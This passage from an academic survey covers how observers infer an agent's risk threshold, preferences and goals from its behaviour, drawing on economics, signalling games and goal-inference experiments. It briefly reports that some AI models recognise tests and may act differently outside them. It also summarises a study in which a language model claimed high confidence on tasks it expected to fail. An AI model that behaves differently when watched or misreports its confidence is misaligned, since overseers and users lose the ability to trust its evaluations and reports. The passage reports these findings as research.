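Suppose the operator's threshold is 1%, and the observer wants to be 95% sure of finding it to within half a percentage point. If the risks are spread evenly from 0 to 100%, the density is 1 and the formula gives 738 decisions. If they are spread evenly from 0 to 10%, the density is 10 and 74 decisions are enough. Halving the margin doubles the number of decisions. Laidlaw and Russell also prove that, in general, no method can improve on this by more than a constant factor.

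An observer who could choose the cases would need far fewer. Seven decisions, each testing the midpoint of the remaining range, would narrow the threshold from anywhere between 0 and 100% to a range of less than one percentage point. But the agent would have to face whatever risks the observer set, or at least answer hypothetical questions. Laidlaw and Russell warn that people may find such questions hard to judge in the abstract, so their answers may differ from what they would do.

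If every case is clear, the density near the threshold is zero and no number of decisions is enough to recover it. An operator that always knew whether a rocket would fail would launch the good ones and postpone the others, whatever its threshold. Nobody would quarantine a traveller after a perfectly accurate negative test, so only decisions about uncertain cases, such as a traveller with some symptoms and no test result, show how someone weighs freedom against public health. Laidlaw and Russell prove that without uncertainty, any estimation method will be badly wrong at least half the time for some threshold, however large the sample.

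An agent's uncertainty makes a single threshold easier to infer, as long as the observer knows how uncertain the agent is. Earlier researchers had expected uncertainty to make the agent's preferences harder to infer.

### Agents that make poor use of information

Laidlaw and Russell also consider agents that ignore some of the information available to them. Suppose a sensor would show that half the rockets of one type have a 0.2% risk of failure and the other half a 5.8% risk. The operator ignores the sensor, so it puts the risk at 3% for all of them. Its threshold is 5%, so it launches them all. An observer who reads the sensor, and assumes the operator does too, sees launches at 5.8% and concludes that, of the four candidate thresholds, only 20% is possible. An observer who knows that the operator ignores the sensor uses 3% instead, and correctly keeps both 5% and 20%.

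The formula for the number of decisions still holds if the observer knows which information the agent uses and the agent makes the best decisions it can with that information. The density in the formula is then the density of the agent's cruder estimates.

The task is harder if the observer doesn't know what the agent ignores. The number of decisions needed can then grow with 1/ε², so halving the margin ε can take four times as many. It also grows with the variety of ways the agent might be using its information. The result requires a smoothness condition, which is roughly that if another way of using the information would lead to almost the same decisions at the agent's threshold, it must also be able to do so at nearby thresholds. Laidlaw and Russell give an example in which this condition fails and the threshold stays unknown.

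Assuming that an agent's decisions are nearly optimal is not enough to identify its risk threshold. Suppose one rocket in a thousand has a risk of 3%, and all the others are clearly safe or clearly dangerous. If a needless postponement carries a loss of 1, an operator with a threshold of 5% has an expected loss of 0.57 from launching at 3% and 0.97 from postponing. Postponing anyway adds 0.40 to its expected loss on one rocket in a thousand, or an average of 0.0004 per decision. Its decisions are then nearly optimal, but identical to those of an operator with a threshold of 1%. Laidlaw and Russell prove that this can happen however small the permitted loss is. An observer therefore also needs to know what kind of mistakes the agent makes.

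An agent's threshold may also not reflect its stakes in the way the formula implies. Laidlaw and Russell assume that agents minimise expected cost, and acknowledge that people may not. Someone who treats a 1% risk as if it were 5%, and thinks a failed launch is 19 times as bad as a needless postponement, will stop launching when the risk reaches 1%. The observer can predict this person's decisions correctly, but will infer that they think a failed launch is 99 times as bad.

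If the stakes differ between types of case, the observer can estimate a separate threshold for each. Laidlaw and Russell suggest using this to test fairness. If an emergency doctor had different thresholds for patients with and without insurance, one might conclude that the doctor weighs errors differently for the two groups. The test requires a risk estimate for each patient, but many records contain only decisions and outcomes.

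### Average outcomes and marginal cases

Some tests infer a threshold from how often an agent's decisions turn out well, though this inference can mislead. The economist Gary Becker proposed one for discrimination in lending. If minority borrowers repay their loans more often than white borrowers, the lender may be holding minority applicants to a higher standard. Others have applied the test to police searches by comparing how often police find contraband when they search members of different groups.

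Simoiu, Corbett-Davies and Goel (2016), in *The Problem of Infra-marginality in Outcome Tests for Discrimination*, show how the outcome test can fail. In their example, some white drivers have a 1% chance of carrying contraband and the rest have a 75% chance. For black drivers, the chances are 1% and 50%. Officers can tell the types apart, and they search any driver of either race whose chance is at least 10%. Searches then succeed 75% of the time for white drivers and 50% for black drivers, which wrongly suggests that officers search black drivers on weaker evidence.

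This is the problem of infra-marginality. A threshold sets which cases are barely worth searching, but the success rate is an average over all the cases searched, including those far above the threshold. In the example, no driver is near 10%, and an officer with a threshold of 2% or 40% would have searched the same people.

The same thing can happen with rocket operators. Suppose one operator has a threshold of 5% and faces risks of either 0.5% or 10%, while another has a threshold of 1% and faces risks of either 0.9% or 10%. Both launch only at the lower risk. The more cautious operator's launches fail almost twice as often, because its lower risk is 0.9% rather than 0.5%.

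Adding the share of cases in which the agent acts does not solve the problem. Simoiu and colleagues construct two explanations that fit the same records for two groups of drivers, "red" and "blue".

| | Red drivers | Blue drivers |
|---|---|---|
| Share of drivers searched | 71% | 64% |
| Share of searches that find contraband | 39% | 44% |
| Threshold in one explanation | 30% | 35% |
| Threshold in the other explanation | 30% | 25% |

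Officers discriminate against red drivers in one explanation and against blue drivers in the other. The explanations also differ in how widely risk varies among blue drivers. If it varies widely, officers can more easily tell the innocent from the guilty, so they search fewer people and find contraband more often, even with a lower threshold. Simoiu and colleagues note that these risk distributions look quite ordinary.

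An average puts a limit on the threshold. If an operator's risk estimates are accurate, the average risk of its launches cannot be above its threshold, so an operator whose launches fail 2% of the time in the long run must have a threshold of at least 2%. Police officers search when the chance of success is above their threshold, so their success rate is an upper limit on the threshold.

To estimate the threshold more precisely, the observer has to make assumptions about the risks. In an economic model by Knowles, Persico and Todd, drivers adjust how often they carry contraband to their chance of being searched, which implies that the success rate of searches equals the threshold. Critics reply that this requires every driver to know their chance of being searched.

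Simoiu and colleagues instead assume that the risks in each group follow a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1. Each group in each police department then has three unknowns (the average risk, the spread of the risks and the threshold), but the records contain only a search rate and a success rate. Ten departments and four groups would give 120 unknowns and only 80 observed rates. To reduce the unknowns to 66, Simoiu and colleagues model the average and the spread each as a combination of a group effect and a department effect. If these assumptions about the distribution of risk are wrong, the inferred thresholds may be wrong too.

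### Caution and knowledge

An observer who doesn't know what the agent knows can also misjudge how cautious the agent is. Suppose that 1.75% of all rockets would fail if launched, and two operators each launch 98% of theirs. The first has excellent instruments. It estimates a risk of 0.05% for the rockets it launches and 85% for the rest, and its threshold is 0.1%. The second has poor instruments. It estimates a risk of about 1.3% for the rockets it launches and 25% for the rest, and its threshold is 20%. They launch equally often, although the second tolerates 200 times as much risk.

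An observer who knows the overall risk can still rule out some thresholds, by the reasoning that applied to the judge's bail decisions. If r is the overall risk, t the threshold and g the share of rockets the operator launches, then

(1 − g) × t ≤ r ≤ g × t + (1 − g)

At the lower limit, every launched rocket is perfectly safe, and at the upper limit, every postponed one is certain to fail. Doval and colleagues show that any risk between these limits is possible, depending on what information the agent has. For an overall risk of 1.75%, the four thresholds allow the following.

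| Threshold | Share of rockets the operator could launch |
|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0 to 98.3% |
| 1% | 0 to 99.2% |
| 5% | 65% to 100% |
| 20% | 91% to 100% |

An operator that launches half its rockets must have a threshold of 0.1% or 1%, because with a higher threshold it would need stronger evidence of danger to cancel the other half than the overall risk allows. An operator that launches every rocket must have a threshold of 5% or 20%. If an operator launches 98% of its rockets, all four thresholds are possible, and the observer learns nothing about which is right.

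An operator's failure rate can rule out low thresholds but not high ones. If 1.3% of its launches fail in the long run, and its estimates are accurate, its threshold cannot be 0.1% or 1%. But if only 0.05% fail, all four thresholds remain possible, because an operator with a threshold of 20% and excellent instruments would launch the same rockets as a cautious one. An agent with a very good safety record may therefore be well informed rather than cautious.

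A bad record is also ambiguous if the agent's estimates may be wrong. If an operator with a 1% threshold mistakes a 3% risk for 0.5%, it will launch, and such launches will fail 3% of the time. An observer who assumes accurate estimates will conclude that the operator tolerates a risk of at least 3%. But as Dominitz and Manski note, a wrong estimate changes the decision only if it and the true risk are on opposite sides of the threshold.

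The observer can test for consistency even without knowing the agent's information, if that information stays the same while the stakes change. Doval and colleagues consider an agent that makes two decisions with the same information, where one option is more attractive in the second. If the agent chooses that option in the first decision, it should also choose it in the second. Suppose the operator has to say whether it would launch a rocket for an ordinary fee and for double that fee, given the same information about the rocket. If it would launch only for the ordinary fee, no estimate of the risk and no fixed cost of failure can explain both answers.

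If the operator would launch only for the double fee, the observer can bound the product of the operator's estimated odds of failure and L, the cost it assigns to a failure. If a needless postponement costs 1 with the ordinary fee and 2 with the double fee, that product must lie between 1 and 2. An operator that thinks a failure costs 99 must then put the risk between 1% and 2%, and one that thinks it costs 19 must put the risk between 5% and 9.5%. Offers at other fees would narrow the range for the product, but the observer would still need to know the operator's risk estimate to find its threshold.

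## Agents that know they are being watched

The agents discussed so far do not take the observer into account. But a rocket operator may postpone a launch because a customer is watching, and the customer then has to work out whether the operator is cautious or only wants to look cautious.

### Signalling, pooling and separating

Economists model this situation as a signalling game. The agent has a type, such as cautious or reckless, which it knows and the observer does not. The agent acts, and the observer updates its beliefs about the type, then responds in a way that matters to the agent. In an equilibrium, each type does what is best for it given the response it expects, and the observer derives its beliefs from the types' behaviour using Bayes' rule wherever the rule applies. In a separating equilibrium, the types act differently, so the action reveals the type. In a pooling equilibrium,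 they act alike, so the observer's beliefs don't change.

Suppose a customer thinks an operator is 60% likely to be cautious and 40% likely to be reckless. The operator has a rocket with a doubtful valve. Delaying the launch lowers a cautious operator's payoff by 1 and a reckless operator's by 5, because the reckless one minds the risk less. The customer will keep hiring the operator if it thinks the operator is probably cautious, and it takes a launch with a doubtful valve as a sign of recklessness.

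A cautious operator gives up 1 by holding back, and a reckless one gives up 5. If the customer's business is worth 3, only the cautious operator holds back, so the customer learns the operator's type for certain. If it is worth 8, both types hold back, so seeing the operator hold back leaves the customer's estimate of the chance that the operator is cautious at 60%. If it is worth less than 1, neither type holds back, and the customer again learns nothing.

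Some cases fall in between. Suppose the operator earns 8 times the probability that the customer assigns to the operator being cautious. If both types always held back, each would earn 8 × 0.6 = 4.8, which is less than the 5 a reckless operator loses by holding back. In equilibrium, the reckless operator holds back nine times in ten. Seeing an operator hold back then raises the customer's probability that it is cautious only from 60% to 62.5%, which makes the reward exactly 5, equal to the reckless operator's loss.

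When both types always hold back, no launch happens, so Bayes' rule does not determine what the customer should conclude from a launch. The example assumed that the customer would find a launch suspicious. If the customer instead kept hiring operators that launched, neither type would have a reason to hold back.

An observer who overlooks the reckless operator's concern for their reputation will mistake the postponement for a low risk tolerance. The observer's predictions may hold while the customer is there, but they will fail once the operator has nobody to impress. Similarly, some AI models can recognise tests, so they may behave differently outside them.

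### Reputations that rest on a small doubt

An agent that acts repeatedly can build a reputation. In *Reputation and Imperfect Information*, Kreps and Wilson (1982) study a chain store that faces one possible rival in each of several towns, in turn. If a rival enters, the chain can share the market, which pays it 0, or start a price war, which costs it 1. It earns more than 1 in any town where the rival stays out. A rival gains 0.5 from entering if the chain shares, and loses 0.5 if the chain fights.

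The economist Reinhard Selten showed that if everyone knows the chain's payoffs, it can't frighten later rivals by fighting early ones, although that seems a natural strategy. In the last town there is nobody left to frighten, so the chain will share and the rival will enter. Nothing the chain does in the second-last town can change that, so it will share there too, and the same argument applies to every earlier town.

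In Kreps and Wilson's version, the rivals think there is a small chance that the chain is "strong", meaning that it prefers fighting to sharing. A weak chain can now gain by imitating a strong one. The table shows the equilibrium when the rivals start with a 10% probability that the chain is strong.

| Towns left | Probability of a strong chain | Chance that a weak chain would fight | Probability of a strong chain after a fight |
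|---|---|---|---|
| 5 or more | 10% | 100% | 10% |
| 4 | 10% | 78% | 12.5% |
| 3 | 10% | 33% | 25% |
| 2 | 25% | 33% | 50% |
| 1 | 50% | 0 | 100% |

With five or more towns left, either type of chain would fight, so a fight would teach the rivals nothing. The rivals expect a fight and stay out, so none occurs. Near the end, a weak chain has less future business to protect and often gives in, so a fight is evidence that the chain is strong. Even if the rivals initially put the chance of a strong chain at one in a thousand, they stay out while more than ten towns remain.

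The result also depends on how rivals interpret acts they did not expect. Kreps and Wilson describe another equilibrium for two towns and a chain that is probably strong. In it, both strong and weak chains share the first town's market because the next rival would take a fight as a sign of weakness. This belief is consistent with Bayes' rule because neither type fights in that town. Kreps and Wilson exclude the belief as implausible by requiring that a fight never make the chain look weaker.

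*Predation, Reputation, and Entry Deterrence* (Milgrom and Roberts, 1982) reaches similar conclusions but assumes a different kind of uncertainty. In its model, fighting always costs the chain money in the short run, but rivals suspect that the chain may be following a simple rule of fighting every entrant. Suppose every rival could earn at least 75% as much elsewhere as it would by entering unopposed. If rivals think there is about a one-in-a-thousand chance that the chain follows this rule, a chain that always fights will face at most four entries, however many towns there are. If they think the chance is one in a billion, it will face at most 14.

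Milgrom and Roberts also find that a reputation is worth more when the agent can use it sooner and more often. This is awkward for an observer who plans a long study, because more future interactions give the agent more reason to put on an act.

### Why a false reputation wears off

The rivals in these models see exactly what the chain does, but often an observer sees only results, which also depend on luck. Cripps, Mailath and Samuelson (2004), in *Imperfect Monitoring and Impermanent Reputations*, prove that under such conditions an agent cannot permanently keep up a false reputation for behaviour that it would abandon once everyone knew its type.

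Suppose a reckless operator prepared every launch as carefully as a cautious one. Customers would expect the same results from both types, so they would blame any failure on bad luck. Failures then wouldn't hurt the reckless operator's reputation, and it would have no reason to take care. So in equilibrium it must cut corners at least sometimes, and its record slowly diverges from a cautious operator's. This argument applies directly when customers respond only to their current beliefs, and the theorem extends the conclusion to more complicated behaviour.

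Perfect monitoring can preserve a false reputation. If customers could see every step of the preparation, a single lapse would expose the operator, and the fear of exposure could keep it careful indefinitely. When customers see only noisy results, each small lapse has almost no effect on the operator's reputation, but together the lapses form a pattern that customers can see.

The theorem does not specify how long this takes. Suppose 1% of carefully prepared launches fail and 10% of carelessly prepared ones do. If a reckless operator is careless half the time, a customer who starts with even odds needs to see about 90 launches on average to reach odds of 100 to 1 that it is reckless. If it is careless only one time in 20, the customer needs about 5,100. The theorem also assumes that the agent's type never changes. Cripps and colleagues point out that reputations can last if something, such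 as changes of management, keeps renewing uncertainty about the agent's type.

Sometimes the agent can also influence what the observer sees. In *The Confidence Game*, Arghal, Sarkar and Saeedi Bidokhti (2026) model an AI agent that reports how confident it is before a user decides whether to give it a task. The agent earns a fee for each task it is given, and the user sees how well it does only on those tasks. An agent that expects to fail can report low confidence, giving up the fee to keep a failure off its record.

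Fully honest reporting is not an equilibrium in this model. If the user believed every agent was honest, she would take a failure after a confident report as an honest mistake, so an agent could bluff without harming its reputation for honesty. In an experiment, a language model in the agent's role claimed high confidence on 56% of the tasks it had been told it would probably fail.

### The ratchet effect

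Agents may also hide their type because the observer would use the information against them. Economists call this the ratchet effect, after the way planners raise a factory's target once it has shown that it can produce more. Managers who expect this keep output below what the factory could produce.

Suppose a customer wants an operator to fly at a risk of 3%, once this year and once next year. A risk-tolerant operator would fly for any fee above 2, and a cautious one would want at least 6. The customer doesn't know which kind of operator it is dealing with, and offers a fee of 4.

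If there were only one flight, the risk-tolerant operator would accept the fee of 4 and gain 2, and the cautious one would refuse, so the answer would reveal the operator's type. With a second flight next year, accepting 4 still reveals that the operator is risk-tolerant, and the customer will then offer it barely more than 2 for that flight. If the risk-tolerant operator refuses and the customer then offers 6, it gains 4 next year. With a discount factor of 0.9, that gain is worth 3.6 now, which is more than the 2 it would gain this year by accepting, so it refuses. It would accept this year only for a fee of at least 5.6, which is nearly what the cautious operator wants.

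An observer who sees the refusal might conclude that the operator won't accept a 3% risk for 4, even though it would if nobody were going to use its answer. The customer could get an honest answer by committing in advance to pay 4 in both years, whatever the operator says. But the operator has to believe this promise, because the customer would like to break it after hearing the answer.

### Paying a cost and tying one's hands

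An agent that really is cautious or peaceful may want to prove it. The political scientist James Fearon distinguished two ways to do so. The agent can sink a cost, which means giving up something now that it won't get back whatever it does later, or it can tie its hands, which means arranging to suffer a penalty if it breaks its word. Both can reveal what the agent already wants, but only tying its hands also changes what it will later want to do.

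Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, apply this distinction to competition over AI. They consider a future in which the United States is about to gain AI powerful enough to let it dominate other countries indefinitely. A rival might start a war to prevent this, unless the United States can show that it would not use its advantage to threaten the rival's survival.

Suppose that each side would lose 10 in a war, and that dominating the rival would be worth 50 to an aggressive United States and nothing to a restrained one. A restrained United States would sacrifice up to 10 to avoid the war. An aggressive one would sacrifice up to 60, because it would also gain the 50. The aggressive type can therefore match any sacrifice the restrained type would make, so the rival cannot use the sacrifice to tell them apart. In the example of the doubtful valve, holding back could reveal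 caution because the cautious operator lost less by doing it, but here the aggressive type has more to gain from looking harmless.

Tying hands works better in the model. If breaking the promise carries a penalty of 50 or more, even an aggressive United States will keep it. Both types make the promise, so the rival still cannot tell them apart, but it can predict that neither will attack. A pooling equilibrium can therefore be enough for an observer who only needs to predict an agent's actions without learning its goals.

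A large enough penalty is hard to find. Voters might not punish a government for breaking a promise to an adversary, and a state that dominated the world might not care about its reputation abroad. Patell and Guest speculatively suggest that the United States could keep many of its AI chips in a country that would seize or destroy them if it broke its promise. But an aggressive state with powerful AI might take the chips back by force, or be so rich that losing them would not matter.

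The government's aims may also change after it sends the signal. Suppose domination would cost the rival 100, and war would still cost it 10. Even if the rival is sure that the United States is restrained today, it will avoid war only if it thinks the chance of a later change is 10% or less.

These results are based on the assumptions that the advantage is coming and that using it would carry almost no risk. Patell and Guest think that real rivals would be unsure whether such an advantage is possible and whether the United States would get it or use it. In that case, a rival may need only a little reassurance to decide against war, so weaker signals could be enough.

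The observer also has to know how much an agent actually gave up to send a signal. When the AI developer Anthropic announced in November 2026 that it had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, its shares rose by about 7%, as Nolan reported in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (2026).

### Choosing under scrutiny

Scrutiny can change decisions even when the agent has no type to hide. Cheung and Wang (2026), in *Scrutiny and Conservatism*, model an agent that expects someone to compare its choice, in hindsight, with the best option it had. The agent first decides which options to make available, then receives private information and picks one. If K is the strength of the scrutiny, the agent values a set of options at

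expected benefit − K × expected gap between the best option in hindsight and the chosen one

In one example, a physician treats patients who are equally likely to be of type 1 or type 2. A test result either raises the chance of type 1 to 60% or lowers it to 40%. The table shows how much good each treatment does.

| Treatment | Type 1 | Type 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Established | 10 | 1 |
| Standard | 5 | 6 |
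| Experimental | 14 | −2.5 |

When only the first two treatments are available, the physician picks the established one after a favourable test and the standard one otherwise, for an average benefit of 6. Adding the experimental treatment raises the average benefit to 6.5, because it is the best choice after a favourable test. But it also raises the average gap in hindsight from 2 to 3.5, because a type 1 patient who received the standard treatment could have had a benefit of 14. If K is above 1/3, the physician prefers not to have the experimental treatment available.

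This physician never uses the experimental treatment, so an observer who sees only which treatment each patient gets could easily conclude, wrongly, that the physician thinks it harmful or too risky. The choices between the other two treatments don't reveal the scrutiny either. The best result in hindsight is the same whichever of the two the physician picks, so the physician always picks the one with the higher expected benefit.

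Cheung and Wang prove that an agent's preferences between sets of options determine only a minimum level of scrutiny, paired with the least informative private information consistent with those preferences. Stronger scrutiny combined with better information can explain the same preferences. An observer who also knows how often the agent picks each option from a given set can work out the agent's private information, and from that the level of scrutiny.

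The model also predicts that scrutiny makes agents gather more information than is worthwhile. Cheung and Wang cite a study of the American military health system, where some patients cannot sue for negligent care. Physicians ordered about 22% fewer diagnostic tests for those patients, with no measurable harm. This fits the model, though Cheung and Wang do not claim that hindsight scrutiny is the only explanation.

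Demanding fuller records can therefore change the behaviour they are meant to capture. In another of Cheung and Wang's examples, a manager can raise the expected return from 4 to 5 by exploring a novel project alongside a safe one. If the manager has to disclose every project considered, including rejected ones, the novel project is worth exploring only when K is below 1. If rejected projects can stay confidential, the limit rises to 2. Under full disclosure, a manager with a K between 1 and 2 would not consider the novel project, so the record would be complete but would not mention it.

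## Experiments in which the true goal is known

An observer who infers an agent's goal from its behaviour can seldom check whether the inference is right. Researchers can check it if they set the goal themselves, show an observer what the agent does, and compare the observer's answer with the goal they chose. Most experiments that do this use simulated agents, because a person's goals are harder to set precisely. Psychologists have also used people as observers and measured how closely their judgements agree with those of a mathematical model.

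### How people infer goals

In *Action understanding as inverse planning*, Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009) showed 16 people animations of a dot moving through a maze with three marked goals. They told them that the dot was an intelligent alien on its way to one of the goals. Each of the 99 animations paused before the alien arrived, and the participants rated how likely each goal was.

Goal A was always in the upper right corner and goal B in the lower right, and a wall rose from the bottom edge between them and the alien. When the wall was solid, the shortest route to either goal went round the top of it, so participants who saw the alien go that way thought A and B similarly likely. When the wall had a gap, the shortest route to B went through it, and participants who saw the alien go round the wall instead rated A nearly twice as likely as B. The experimenters had drawn some of these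 routes round the wall to end at B. On those routes, participants favoured the wrong goal until the alien turned towards B, although their guess was reasonable given what they had seen.

In a second experiment, another 16 people saw the alien's whole route and judged which goal it had been pursuing at an earlier point. In a third, 23 people saw up to four routes by the same alien and judged which of two routes it would take from a new starting point. If the alien had made large detours through the same spot from different places, participants expected it to pass through that spot again.

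Baker and colleagues compared the participants' answers with four models. In all four, the alien chooses its moves partly at random, with efficient moves more likely, and the observer applies Bayes' rule. The models differ in the goals they allow. The table shows the correlation between each model's predictions and the participants' average answers, where 1 is perfect agreement.

| What the model allows | Goal judged partway | Goal judged afterwards | New route predicted |
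|---|---|---|---|
| One fixed goal | 0.82 | 0.57 | −0.03 |
| A goal that may change on the way | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.54 |
| A fixed goal, perhaps with a stop on the way | 0.93 | 0.58 | 0.96 |
| Only the latest move counts | 0.96 | 0.91 | 0.54 |

The correlation of 0.97 is weaker evidence for Bayesian reasoning than it looks, because a rule based only on the alien's latest move reaches 0.96. Most of the routes led fairly clearly towards one goal, so nearly any sensible method would give the same answers. The mazes with gaps are more informative because, after the alien had gone round the wall, its latest move sometimes fitted A and B equally well, and only its earlier route favoured A. The participants took the earlier route into account, which the latest-move rule can't do.

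No single model agreed best with the participants in all three experiments. Participants seemed to allow for changes of mind in the first two and for planned stops in the third. Baker and colleagues found that in each experiment, the model that agreed best with the participants also assigned the highest probability to the dot's routes. People may therefore infer what kind of goal an agent has as well as which goal it is. But the experimenters had told participants that the dot was an agent with goals, whereas an observer outside the laboratory may have to work that out.

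### How people infer preferences

Choices between bags of candy are closer to the shopping records that economists study. In *People learn other people's preferences through inverse decision-making*, Jern, Lucas and Kemp (2017) gave 43 students 47 cards. Each card showed the bags someone had been offered and the bag they had taken, which always contained a candy X. The students ranked the cards by how strongly each choice suggested that the person liked X.

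They gave the highest rank to someone who took a bag with only X in it when the other bag held four different candies. They gave a low rank to someone who took X and three other candies over a single candy. The noisy-choice formula explains why. Suppose every other candy is worth 1 to the person, X is worth either 3 or 1, and β is 1. The person takes X alone over the four candies 27% of the time if X is worth 3 and 5% of the time if it is worth 1, a likelihood ratio of 5.7. The person takes the four candies that include X over a single candy 99% of the time if X is worth 3 and 95% of the time if it is worth 1, a ratio of only 1.04.

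Across all 47 cards, the model's ranking had a correlation of 0.98 with the students' average ranking, although Jern and colleagues had not fitted the model to the students' answers. The one clear difference involved 13 cards that revealed nothing about X, five because they showed only one bag and eight because they showed X in every bag. The model ranked all 13 equally, but the students ranked the cards with only one bag lowest, perhaps because it was obvious that nobody had made a choice.

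Another 42 students ranked the same choices, with electric shocks in place of candies, by how well the person seemed to tolerate shock X. The correlation fell to 0.90, or 0.93 if the model considered whether X was the most tolerable shock instead of how tolerable it was. Individual students also disagreed more. Jern and colleagues listed ten simple features of a choice, such as how many options the person had passed up, and fitted rules based on them to each student's ranking. For 21 of the 39 students analysed, a rule with a single feature did better than the Bayesian model. With candies, even a rule with all ten features did not beat the model for 13 of 41 students. So the Bayesian model describes average judgements about pleasant things very well, but many people seem to use shortcuts when the options are unpleasant.

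A later experiment tested whether people expect others to choose perfectly. Thirty participants compared pairs of choices that would be equally informative if the chooser always took the best option. For example, one person might choose X over A once and another might do so several times. A perfect optimiser would make the same choice each time, so the repetitions would add no information. In all eight comparisons, participants on average saw stronger evidence of a liking for X in the choices of the person the noisy-choice model favoured.

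The choosers in these experiments were imaginary, so there was no real liking for X against which to check people's inferences. The results show that people reason roughly as if others were noisily rational, but not that they reach the right answer. Someone who watched Beth give in to the donuts day after day could agree closely with the model and share its mistake about what she prefers.

Using real people would not easily solve this. Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) point out in *Human irrationality* that an experimenter has to infer a real person's reward function. If the experimenter is wrong about how people make mistakes, the "true" answer will be wrong too. They therefore simulated their demonstrators.

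### Learning how the demonstrator chooses

An observer who doesn't know how an agent makes its choices might try to learn this from its behaviour, along with its goals. Shah, Gundotra and colleagues tested this in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (2019), using 14-by-14 grids in which seven squares carried rewards or penalties. They simulated twelve demonstrators. One was optimal and five were biased: two discounted the future hyperbolically, one planned only a few steps ahead, and two were over- or underconfident about where their moves would take them. The other six were noisy versions of the first six.

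The observer was a neural network that learned the planner, meaning the way a demonstrator turns rewards into actions, and used it to infer the rewards. It did this in one of two ways:

- It saw 7,000 demonstrations whose rewards it knew, learned the planner from them, and then inferred the rewards behind another 1,000.
- It knew none of the rewards. It first learned to plan like an optimal agent, and then adjusted the planner and the rewards together to fit 8,000 demonstrations.

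Shah and colleagues compared these methods with networks based on the assumption that the demonstrator is optimal or noisily rational. They scored the inferred rewards by running a perfect planner on them and measuring the percentage of the maximum true reward it earned. The table shows some of the results.

| Demonstrator | Assumed optimal | Assumed noisily rational | Planner learned, some rewards known | Planner learned, no rewards known |
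|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimal | 87.3 | 73.9 | 86.9 | 88.5 |
| Short-sighted | 82.8 | 77.0 | 81.0 | 82.6 |
| Noisily rational | 8.5 | 90.7 | 91.4 | 91.3 |
| Noisy, with hyperbolic discounting it doesn't foresee | 52.8 | 77.3 | 98.5 | 75.8 |
| Average of all twelve | 67.0 | 79.7 | 89.5 | 86.4 |

Learning the planner gave better results on average than assuming either standard model. The worst result in the table came from assuming that a noisy demonstrator was optimal, because the observer then had to treat every mistake as evidence of what the demonstrator wanted.

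The method without known rewards worked only because the network started out as an optimal planner. When Shah and colleagues left out that step, the average score fell from 86.4% to 2.6%. Yet the network without this start predicted behaviour better. After the experimenters moved the walls, it predicted 72% of the optimal demonstrator's actions, compared with 64% for the other network. As one would expect from Armstrong and Mindermann's argument, the observer could learn to predict behaviour well from behaviour alone, but needed an assumption about the demonstrator's competence to learn its goal.

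Learning the planner also reduced accuracy, because a neural network plans only approximately. An exact planner that assumed optimality scored 98.1% on the optimal demonstrator, about ten percentage points more than the networks. It also scored at least 96% on four of the five biased demonstrators without noise, though it made no allowance for their biases. To explain similar results with the networks, Shah and colleagues suggest that if a demonstrator eventually reaches the best square and stays there, an observer needs to learn little more than where that square is. The score is therefore a lenient test of whether the observer has understood the demonstrator's goals. On the plain noisy demonstrator, the exact planner scored only 8.7%.

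The experiment also assumed that a demonstrator plans the same way on every grid. Shah and colleagues call this a strong assumption because people may use different rules of thumb for different tasks. If they do, an observer who learns a person's habits from tasks with known goals could wrongly apply those habits to other tasks.

### Mistakes that reveal a goal

A biased agent's goals can be easier to infer than a perfect agent's if the observer knows the bias. Chan and colleagues simulated a driver approaching two other cars, using four reward functions that differed in how much the driver valued speed. A driver who planned seven steps ahead merged between the two cars under all four. A driver who planned three steps ahead also merged if it valued speed little, but otherwise tried to overtake by going off the road.

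The observer knew how far ahead the driver planned and initially gave each of the four reward functions a probability of 25%. The table shows the average probability it gave the true reward function after watching the driver. This is a geometric average, calculated from the reported log losses.

| Steps the driver plans ahead | Probability of the true reward function |
|---|---|
| 3 | 50% |
| 5 | 44% |
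| 7 | 25% |

The driver who planned furthest ahead revealed almost nothing about the reward, because good driving looked the same whatever the reward was. The drivers who cared most about speed could be distinguished from the rest by their bad driving.

Chan and colleagues found the same effect in 20 randomly generated environments with ten states each. They simulated eight kinds of departure from perfect rationality, including noise, optimism, short-sightedness and an exaggerated belief in one's control over events. The observer chose among 64 reward functions and knew both the kind and the strength of the bias. With enough behaviour to watch, the observer learned more from a biased agent than from a perfectly rational one for every bias except a distorted sense of gains and losses, provided the bias was set to its most informative strength. At many other strengths, the observer learned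 less.

The advantage depends on knowing the agent's bias. When the observer treated a biased agent as merely noisy, it could do worse than if it had ignored the behaviour and kept its original probabilities. For example, a short-sighted agent might take a small reward nearby because it doesn't look far enough ahead to notice a larger one. An observer who assumes the agent saw both will conclude that it values the small reward nearly as much as the large one, or more.

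The observer's model did not have to be exact, though. In many cases, an observer who knew the kind of bias but not its strength still did better than one who assumed noisy rationality. So did an observer who knew that the agent was short-sighted but used the wrong formula for it. Chan and colleagues suggest training people to act short-sightedly when they demonstrate a task to a robot, but had not tried this with real people. A demonstrator who overdid it would mislead the robot unless the robot could detect the exaggeration.

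### How much a small error costs

*On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong, Bhatia and Dragan, 2022) studied whether an observer with a nearly correct model of an agent also infers a nearly correct goal. In its grid experiments, the agent could stop at a waypoint worth 1 or continue past lava to a goal worth more, and the observer had to infer how much the goal was worth. Moves went in an unintended direction 30% of the time.

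Some of the simulated demonstrators underestimated this risk. In a simplified version of the problem, suppose an agent gets 1 for stopping at the waypoint. If it goes on, it has a 50% chance of reaching the goal and gets nothing if it fails, so going on is worthwhile only if the goal is worth more than 2. An agent that thinks its chance is 80% will go on for anything above 1.25. An observer who assumes the agent knows the true odds will conclude that the goal is worth at least 2, when it may be worth only 1.3. Other demonstrators cared too little about the future, so they were more inclined to stop at the waypoint, which made the goal look less valuable than it was.

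For both biases, the error in the inferred reward grew steadily with the difference between the demonstrator's real behaviour and the observer's model of it, and small differences did not cause large errors. Hong and colleagues found the same pattern in Lunar Lander, a computer game in which the player steers a spacecraft onto a landing pad. The observer had to infer the pad's position from the way the craft flew.

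Hong and colleagues then used ten real players, whose true goal they knew because the game fixed the position of the pad. The players often failed to allow for gravity and crashed before they had moved far enough sideways. The researchers trained a program to imitate the players' combined behaviour, then gave the observer a series of models that mixed this imitation with near-perfect play in different proportions. The observer located the pad more accurately when the model contained more of the imitation.

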